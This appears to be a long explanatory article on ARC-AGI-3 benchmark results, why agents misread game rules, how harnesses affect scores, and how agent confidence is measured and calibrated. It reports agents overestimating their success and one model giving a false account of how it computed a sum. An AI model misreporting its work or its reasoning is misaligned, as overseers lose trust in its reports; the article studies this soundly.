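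The foundation also runs an annual competition whose entries must run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize had scheduled the 2026 results for 4 December. According to Faisal, the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85 per cent, and the best reached 91.25 per cent, compared with a winning score of 24.03 per cent a year earlier.

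### How agents got the rules wrong

Before the scores rose, the foundation examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the models failed. Its staff wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models saw what an action did but did not fit it into a correct model of the game. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it to paint a target pattern. By step 4, Opus knew that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen that another key poured the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to point the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero. In another game, Opus discovered that it should rotate a shape before placing it, but then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal. In the shop,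 an agent would make this sort of mistake if it saw a new account with a lowercase address log in and wrongly concluded that the login code treats new accounts differently.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then used its actions to test ideas that would make sense only in Breakout. Gemini 3.1 Pro had recognised Sokoban and Blocksworld behind random names, which could only help because those really were the problems it had been given. Here the games resembled familiar ones only superficially, and the resemblance misled the models.

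Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter until the second level, which required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept to its theory, decided that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. In another game, it had the right idea about mirrored movement by step 4 and won the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the axis of the mirror could move, but then began to follow invented rules about punching holes.

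ARC Prize describes the difference between the models in terms of compression, or reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a short but wrong rule and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the right one, but had trouble committing to any. In the mirror game, it named the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

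The analysis gives examples of each failure without counting how often it occurred. The ordinary test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so that reasoning came from a special mode designed to make the model describe its thinking. The comparison between the two models is therefore suggestive at best.

### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra's notes look quite different. In the Standard harness, where the model decides what to write down for later turns, Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that it made up as it played. In a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 identify mechanisms by colour, and the note lists, in order, how long each should become. In another game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20),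 carrying nothing and facing west.

Such a note works much like a state in a planning problem. It omits almost everything in a grid of 4,096 cells and keeps the few facts that determine what happens next. The note about the mechanisms also depends on a rule, since the model could choose those three changes only if it had some idea of what each would do. Astra's notes turn the mechanism into a plan, which GPT-5.5 had often failed to do even when it named the right mechanism.

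It's harder to say how much the notation contributed. The foundation had seen similar notes from other models and thought Astra's stood out for their precision. It picked the examples from Astra's replays and didn't test whether the model plays worse when it has to write in ordinary sentences. The notation may have helped Astra reason, or understanding a game may make it easier for a model to write good notes. Astra also scored far higher with the Provider Adapter, where it didn't depend on its visible notes in the same way.

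### What does the harness contribute?

The harness may have caused some of the failures in the 160 replays. OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders also found that, in its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned for a long time about each move and made little progress. They traced much of this to two features of the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

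Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. They kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which condenses the history, as Codex does, instead of cutting off its start. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so it's unclear how much each setting mattered. The company also has an interest in the result, since it sells the interface it recommends. But the foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on hidden games support the result. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. Changing the effort setting made a difference of up to 45 points in the Standard harness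 but only about 3 with the adapter, presumably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must work the game out again at every turn.

The foundation still considers the Standard harness a fair test. Every model gets the same interface and all the information it needs to solve the game, and must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The foundation also has good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build some around three public games, then tested them on the rest. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Such scores may largely reflect what the designers knew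 about the games.

OpenAI objects that the official harness tests its model in a condition its customers rarely meet. Sol learned to work through long tasks with its earlier reasoning available, and OpenAI's products keep that reasoning. Chollet accepted part of this objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

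The Provider Adapter score seems to be the better evidence of whether a model can work out the rules. The people who set the human baseline remembered why they had made their earlier moves, while a model in the Standard harness keeps only the reasons it wrote down. The Standard score is more useful for predicting how an agent will perform when it has to rely on its notes, as the agent in the shop does after the harness condenses its history. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in that harness, 81.2 to 70.3 per cent, may therefore matter for long jobs, even though both models score close to 100 with the adapter. The adapter also has a drawback for anyone who wants to check which rule a model has inferred, because the foundation can't read the preserved reasoning.

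### Writing the rules as a program

Some agents write their theory of a game as a program. For the painting game that defeated Opus 4.7, a much simplified version might look like this:

```
def predict(state, action):
    if action == ROTATE:
        state.direction = next_direction(state.direction)
    if action == DIP:
        state.canvas[state.direction] = state.paint
    return state
```

The second rule uses the direction that the first one changes, which is the connection Opus missed. Unlike a note, a program like this lets the agent run its theory on every move it has made so far and compare the predictions with what happened. If the program predicts paint on the left but the game showed paint on the right, the theory is wrong somewhere. Once the predictions match, the agent can also use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the real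 game, so the agent can try thousands of sequences in the program without lowering its score.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema around this idea. The agent first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that models how actions change them, tests the program against the history and uses it to plan. When a new observation contradicts the program, the agent revises both the program and the plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.3 per cent for the same model in the official harness. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 98.98 per cent.

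Those figures are somewhat inflated. When a game's score was below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and anyone building a harness can study them. But a second attempt can't explain most of an 82-point gain. Memory probably explains some of it, since OpenAI's two settings alone had raised Sol's score to 38.3 per cent.

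Agents also write such programs without a designer prescribing the steps. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code, and the model built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added programs to model the rules of combat, model the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw. TheoryCoder-2 similarly had GPT-4o write a Python model of each grid game, but its designers had decided what kinds of program to write.

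Smaller models can use the method too. In "The Duck", a Tufa Labs entry that won a mid-competition prize, an open model with 27 billion parameters plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team found the model did worse with their hand-built tools than when it improvised. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests each idea about a game with a short batch of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it can still find after its context window fills up. The rejected ideas serve the same purpose as "age of account ruled out" in the shop agent's notes. The system runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any one component,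 so it doesn't show how much the files or the experiments contributed.

The strongest models may not need to write programs. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning but isn't designed to let it run code. A program is still useful because a person can read it and see what rule the agent is relying on.

### Right answers from wrong rules

In the invented grid puzzle, "keep the larger shape" fits both examples and leaves the 5s in the test grid. But so does "keep the wider shape". In every one of those grids, the larger shape is two cells wide and the smaller one is one cell wide. A solver with the wrong rule would get full marks. This grid would tell them apart:

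```
7 0 0 0 0
7 0 0 8 8
7 0 0 0 0
```

The larger shape is the column of 7s, and the wider one is the pair of 8s.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long argued that accuracy alone can't show whether a model has grasped the intended idea. In 2025 Mitchell and colleagues tested this on ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles built around basic concepts such as "inside" and "above". They asked models for both the output grid and the rule in words, and judged the two separately. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features considerably more often than people's did, so accuracy overstated how well they grasped the concepts. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, but this understated their grasp because they often stated the intended rule and then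 failed to apply it.

A model may not have used the rule it states. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, and a model might likewise solve a puzzle in the intended way but describe its method badly. The stated rule is therefore weaker evidence of how a model solves puzzles than its answers in cases where the stated and intended rules give different results.

ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence of this second kind, because later levels reuse the rules of earlier ones in new conditions. Opus 4.7's belief about teleporting held on the first level of its game but failed on the second. This is a later and more direct example of the problem that Mitchell and colleagues described, although it comes from a handful of replays. Reusing rules across levels also makes it harder to get a high score with wrong rules than in a grid puzzle with a single test. An agent that finishes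 every level in half the human number of actions must have rules that hold across all of them, though those rules might still fail in a situation that no level contains.

The same limit applies to executable models. A program that reproduces every move so far can be wrong about moves the agent hasn't tried, and usually many different programs fit the same history. The agent can narrow them down by finding an action for which two of them predict different results, and taking it. In ARC-AGI-3 that is fairly safe, since the games are deterministic, the agent can often undo a move, and the rules stay the same. In the shop, trying a capital letter on a test copy carries almost no risk, but an agent that could experiment only on the live shop would have to weigh what it might learn against the risk of locking out customers.

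## How is an agent's confidence measured?

Whether an agent should risk a repair on the live shop depends partly on how likely the repair is to work. To check how reliable the agent's own estimate is, researchers compare its confidence with the outcomes of many attempts. They mostly use three measures, which can rank the same two agents differently.

### Three measures on ten tasks

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual way to compute it. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of successes:

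ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share of successes in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ the number in bin m. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and an agent that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

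*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c of success > c of failure) + ½ P(c of success = c of failure)

A score of 1 means that the agent was more confident in every success than in any failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the agent tends to be more confident when it fails.

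Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed at four.

| Agent | Confidence and successes | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on five tasks (two succeed), 60% on five (two succeed) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| B | 40% on all ten (four succeed) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 80% on five tasks (four succeed), 0% on five (none succeed) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Agent A succeeds at 40 per cent of the tasks in each group, so its confidence is 40 points too high in the 80 per cent group and 20 points too high in the 60 per cent group, an average of 30. To calculate its Brier score, the two successes at 80 per cent confidence count 0.04 each and the three failures 0.64 each, while the two successes at 60 per cent count 0.16 each and the three failures 0.36 each. These add up to 3.4 over ten tasks, for a score of 0.34. For AUROC, the four successes and six failures form 24 pairs.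 The success has the higher confidence in six pairs, the lower in six, and the same in twelve. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5.

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a developer decide which tasks to give it. Agent C is just as well calibrated, and its ratings do help, because a developer who gave it only the tasks it rated at 80 per cent would get four successes out of five. Its AUROC is less than perfect only because the one failure among those tasks has the same rating as the four successes.

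The Brier score reflects both properties. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes Murphy's 1973 method of splitting the score into three terms. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the agent separates likely successes from likely failures, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. With four successes in ten, that last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Miscalibration adds 0.10 to agent A's score, B's score stays at 0.24, and separating successes from failures lowers C's score by 0.16. Because of the last term, Brier scores from tasks with different success rates aren't comparable. For example, an agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time can score below 0.05 by always giving its confidence as 5 per cent.

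Real agents can behave like Agent B. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports that a confidence score based on token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006 for the small model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on command-line tasks, the lowest of the methods compared. Its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is *proper* if an agent gets its best expected score by stating what it believes, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Suppose an agent believes that its repair will work with probability p, but states c. Its expected Brier penalty is

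p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

If an agent believes its answer is correct with probability p and states confidence c, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², where lower is better. The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when c equals p, so the agent minimises its expected score by stating what it believes. If it believes 70 per cent, its expected score is 0.21 when it states 70 per cent and 0.30 when it states 100 per cent.

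Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance |c − y|, an agent whose real confidence was 40 per cent would have an expected penalty of 0.4 + 0.2c, which is lowest when it states 0. ECE doesn't reward full honesty either, because an agent that knew as much as C could get a perfect ECE by saying 40 per cent every time. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing all of them by ten would leave it unchanged.

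ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while others put the same number of predictions in each. Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best. Small samples inflate ECE. If an agent reports 50 per cent confidence on each of five tasks, the share of successes must be at least 10 points away from 50, however good its judgement.

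### From one answer to a whole attempt

Each confidence in the ten-task example refers to a whole task, but earlier research mostly measured confidence in single answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters in two ways. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it judges an answer it has proposed. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers trained the model to predict, before proposing an answer, whether it would answer a question correctly. The right value of P(IK) is the share of the model's sampled answers to that question that are correct.

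A model could learn to predict P(IK) just by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues raise this objection and partly address it by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's. This suggests some self-knowledge, though much of the skill may still come from recognising which questions are generally hard.

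An agent needs more than knowledge to succeed. In the shop, it may know how to compare email addresses correctly and still edit the wrong file. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, therefore replace P(IK) with P(IS), "the probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

The information depends on when the researcher asks:

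- Before the work, the estimating agent has the task description and can read the program's files, but can't change or run anything.
- During the work, it also sees the attempt so far. Kaddour and colleagues ask when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps are complete.
- After the work, it sees the proposed repair and the repaired program, but not the results of the final tests.

In all three cases, a separate agent built on the same model gives the estimate. P(IS) therefore measures how well a model can judge agents of its own kind, which may differ from how well the agent doing the work could judge itself. On the coding tasks, estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, even though more information should help an ideal forecaster.

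Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step doesn't reliably give its chance of completing the whole task, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product is 25 per cent. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance of completing both is 50 per cent. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In general, for steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

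P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, researchers tested whether an agent's steps succeed independently of one another. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from the goal. If the steps were independent, Qwen3.5-9B would have got the first 20 all right in 49 per cent of its attempts, which is the product of their individual success rates. It did so in 62 per cent. This figure is not the chance of completing the task, because an agent can recover from a wrong step. An agent that opens the wrong file first, for example, may lose little.

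### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest method is to ask the agent how confident it is, as a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a line of output, but models tend to give high, round numbers. A small model may hardly vary its answer. In Hathidara (2026), *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Qwen2.5-7B gave 50 per cent at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. A stated percentage may also have little connection with the computation behind the action. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers, for example, had little connection with how it computed the sum.

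Confidence can also be estimated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A common score for an action of L tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L), which keeps long actions from scoring low just because of their length. Such scores partly measure certainty about wording. For example, a model might split its probability between "repair the login page" and "fix the login page", which lowers the score even though both describe the same action.

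The researcher must also combine the scores from different steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares using the last score, the average score and the lowest score. If an agent's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, these methods give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The lowest score is appropriate if one bad step ruins the whole attempt, but it penalises an agent that was unsure about something unimportant.

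Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found that averaging a confidence score over an agent's steps can give the opposite result from taking it at the first step. For Qwen3.5-9B on simulated telecom support, one token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged and 0.23 at the first step. Neither method was reliably better elsewhere.

A program can instead learn how to combine the scores. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of an attempt's token probabilities, such as how they change between steps, and fitted a simple statistical model to past successes and failures. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, ECE was 0.656 for stated confidence and 0.031 for the fitted model, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement was in calibration, presumably because the fitted model had learned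 how rarely the agents succeeded.

Researchers can also repeat the task and check whether the attempts agree. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times. They compared the closing messages and the sets of tools the agent used, and had another model judge whether the attempts reached the same outcome. If one attempt at the login fault used search, edit and test, and another used only search and edit, they share two of three tools and score 2/3. Agreement is misleading when an agent keeps making the same mistake. GPT-4o-mini succeeded at only 11 per cent of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures, and the AUROC fell to 0.34.

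Finally, a probe can predict success from the model's hidden states. Mammen and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the end of each action and trained a classifier on attempts with known outcomes. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on database queries, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.624 for token probabilities. One of their two methods based on hidden states had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of task. The models were small and the attempts lasted at most ten turns, so it isn't clear whether the advantage holds for longer tasks. As with the probes that judged plans, the model may not be able to use this information.

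The last column of the table gives average AUROC from Bouchard and Chauhan's tests of five models on four sets of tasks.

| Method | What it requires | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assesses its own attempt (stated percentage or P(True)) | Text, plus token probabilities for P(True) | One more call to the model | 0.691 |
| Token probabilities | Access to token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
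| Agreement in actions | A task the agent can repeat | Three more attempts | 0.705 |
| Agreement in closing messages | A task the agent can repeat | Three more attempts and a small comparison model | 0.603 |
| Judged agreement in outcomes | A task the agent can repeat | Three more attempts and three calls to a judge | 0.686 |
| Probe | Hidden states and past attempts with known outcomes | Very little once trained | Not tested |

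These averages somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use the best-scoring variant of each method for each model and set of tasks, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. This especially helps token probabilities, which have many variants. Asking the model to assess its attempt seems the sensible default, since it takes little computation and does almost as well as methods that need three more attempts. Repeating a task may also be impossible outside a test environment, for example if the agent has to send an email.

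### How a pooled score can mislead

When an agent states its confidence at every step, researchers often pool all the steps into one score, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an agent has equal numbers of early and late steps and always states 50 per cent confidence, but 70 per cent of its early steps and 30 per cent of its late steps belong to successful attempts. Its pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its confidence is 20 points too low on early steps and 20 points too high on late ones.

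Lin and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B's confidence as it looked up information to answer 300 questions. At the first step, its average confidence in eventual success was 17 percentage points too low. At the sixth and last permitted step, which only 15 attempts reached, it was 32 points too high. The pooled expected calibration error of 0.125 does not show the size or direction of these errors. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident from the start, and more so in the late steps. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap (average confidence minus success rate) separately for each stage of an attempt.

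Pooling can also make confidence look more informative than it is. In ALFWorld, successful attempts tend to end early, while failures often run to the 50-step limit. By step 45, most of the attempts still running will fail, so an agent could get a good AUROC by lowering its confidence at every step, regardless of how its work was going. Lin and colleagues fitted a predictor that used only the step number. Its AUROC was 0.755 on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, compared with 0.533 for the agent's stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, so the agent's stated confidence ranked attempts worse than chance.

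Such a baseline has to use the number of steps taken so far, not the final length of the attempt, which is unknown while the agent is working and may reveal the outcome.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Differences in task difficulty can also inflate a pooled score. Suppose an agent tries an easy job and a hard job four times each. It always reports 75 per cent confidence on the easy job, where three attempts succeed, and 25 per cent on the hard one, where one succeeds. The agent is perfectly calibrated and has a pooled AUROC of 0.75, even though it can't tell which attempts at either job will fail.

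Hathidara separates these abilities by changing which steps the AUROC may compare. Every step carries the outcome of its whole attempt.

| Comparison | How it works | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one | Easy tasks, position in the attempt, or signs that this attempt is going well |
| Between-task | First replaces each confidence with the average for its task | Knowing which tasks are easier |
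| Within-task | Compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks | Position in the attempt, or signs that this attempt is going well |
| Depth-matched within-task | Compares attempts at the same task only at the same step number | Signs that this attempt is going well |

In the example with two jobs, the between-task score is 0.75 and the within-task score is 0.5.

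Matching the depth matters because a within-task score can still be high just because an agent's confidence falls with each step. Suppose a successful attempt takes two steps and a failed attempt at the same task takes four. The agent's confidence is 80 per cent at the first step and 60 at the second in both attempts, then 40 and 20 in the rest of the failed one. The within-task AUROC is 0.75, because the failed attempt has two extra steps with low confidence. The depth-matched score is 0.5, because the agent's confidence was the same at the steps both attempts reached.

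Hathidara applied these comparisons to Qwen2.5-7B on 128 ALFWorld tasks, before any training to improve its confidence. The last column ranks the steps only by step number, with earlier steps higher.

| Comparison | Confidence, first three steps | Confidence, all steps | Step number alone, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.884 | – |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
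| Depth-matched within-task | – | 0.633 | 0.500 |

The agent's pooled score of 0.740 is lower than the score from counting steps. The agent is good at recognising which tasks it tends to solve, but much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one. Its depth-matched score of 0.633 is above chance, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.565 to 0.715, so it picks up something about how the attempt is going. In the first three steps, the within-task evidence is limited because only 20 of the 128 tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt. The larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.456 on that within-task comparison, no better than guessing, although its between-task score was 0.830.

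The score that matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing which faults to give an agent needs good between-task discrimination, meaning confidence that is higher for faults the agent will fix than for those it won't. A developer deciding whether to stop an attempt, or which of three finished repairs to keep, is dealing with a single fault whose difficulty is fixed, and so needs confidence that varies with the quality of the attempt.

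## Do agents know whether they will succeed?

Coding agents usually overestimate their chance of success, often by more than 20 percentage points, and their estimates only weakly separate the tasks they will complete from those they won't. Much of the evidence comes from 2025 models. In some newer tests agents overestimate less, though partly because they succeed more often.

### Before and after a repair

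In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. Separate agents built on the same model estimated an attempt's chance of success before and after it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
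| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The agents erred mostly by being overconfident. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed repairs were 70 per cent or higher, while only 11 per cent of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30 per cent. Forecasting GPT-5.2-Codex's overall success rate of 35 per cent for every task would have given a better Brier score (0.23) than the model's reviews of finished repairs did (0.40). None of the prompts in the experiment beat this simple forecast for any of the three models.

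All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45 per cent, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. A reviewer that had read the repair put the chance at 82 per cent, but the repair failed. With 100 tasks, though, the evidence for a general pattern is weak. The 95 per cent interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the before-and-after differences was significant.

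A second opinion from another model would not have helped much. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether the repair would succeed, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

A smaller test on 25 tasks suggests that bias towards their own work is not the main reason models' estimates are so high. GPT's estimates averaged 74 per cent for its own repairs and 51 for Gemini's, but Gemini's averaged 72 per cent for its own and 91 for GPT's. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. That can't be the whole explanation, since the estimates for repairs were just as inflated before work on them began.

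### Asking for bugs instead of approval

When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to search for flaws before giving an estimate, the average estimates fell to 61 per cent for GPT, 62 for Gemini and 47 for Claude. These were still far too high, but more accurate than those from ordinary reviews. The search raised the cost per repair from 23 cents to 52.

One failed repair to the library catalogue OpenLibrary added a book identifier to the list of fields that a search should return. An ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The reviewer looking for flaws found that later code would drop the new field, and gave it 25 per cent.

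This reviewer evidently learned something, but on average the instruction may only have made the agents more pessimistic. If nearly every estimate is too high, lowering all of them improves calibration even when the agent has found nothing. This seems to have happened with GPT. Its estimates fell by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 points on successful ones, so they separated the two no better than before. Claude's fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. The larger drops on failures suggest that the search for bugs turned up real evidence, but the difference between failures and successes isn't statistically significant for either model.

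The experiment covers only coding tasks, and developers have since replaced all three models. Its estimates of discrimination are also imprecise, especially for Gemini, which had just 22 successes. But the overestimates are much too large to be due to chance.

### Which jobs would an agent accept?

An agent that could predict its failures would be able to turn down tasks it can't do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can predict their success on short Python tasks. They first asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for predictions on 1,140 tasks without solving them. They switched off reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its prediction.

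Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were generally no better at this. Anthropic's models were the exception, and they became steadily less overconfident as their general ability rose.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A correct program earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and the model could decline. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit from accepting is

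p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1,

so a contract is worth taking when p is above 50 per cent. Each contract had an even chance of being one the model could complete. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. After every contract that it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and all the earlier results stayed in its context.

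Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted too many contracts, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half, and its profits rose. It became more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. Even after failing half of the tasks in their records, all the models predicted success more than half the time.

The models' decisions were fairly consistent with their stated confidence. Each model tended to accept a contract when its estimate was above some threshold and decline when it was below. This is evidence that a model's stated confidence is related to what it does, even if the percentage is wrong. The models were also averse to risk, which explains how Sonnet could decline half of the contracts while remaining overconfident.

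The prompt made the test easier by telling the models, including GPT-4.1, to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more selective. A model that became cautious was therefore partly following instructions.

### Does confidence become more accurate during the work?

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent to judge its chances better as it learned more about the program. They ran ten models on 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set than SWE-bench Pro, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call, with a limit of 70 calls.

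The final estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first one for only four of the ten models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates more informative. But it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps their estimates were less informative than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

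Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite drift, with agents growing less confident as they worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through the work, 37 per cent at the halfway point and 17 per cent at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate of 27 per cent. GPT's average fell from 67 to 47 per cent. The decline didn't help to identify failures, because the averages for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 percentage points of each other, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successful ones. Stopping every attempt in which confidence fell would have discarded good repairs along with bad ones.

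Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for an estimate, whereas Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished attempt to a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. An unfinished repair naturally looks incomplete to a reviewer, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in results. The two experiments also used different models and tasks.

On long web searches, waiting until the end to ask an agent for its confidence does seem to help. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports average confidence of 77 per cent halfway through an attempt, though only 31 per cent of attempts went on to succeed. Confidence predicted failure poorly for most of the search and much better near the end. The pattern held for Qwen3.5-122B across three different ways of asking. Coding may differ because a search often ends with a page that confirms the answer, while a finished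 repair can look right and still fail tests that the agent never sees.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

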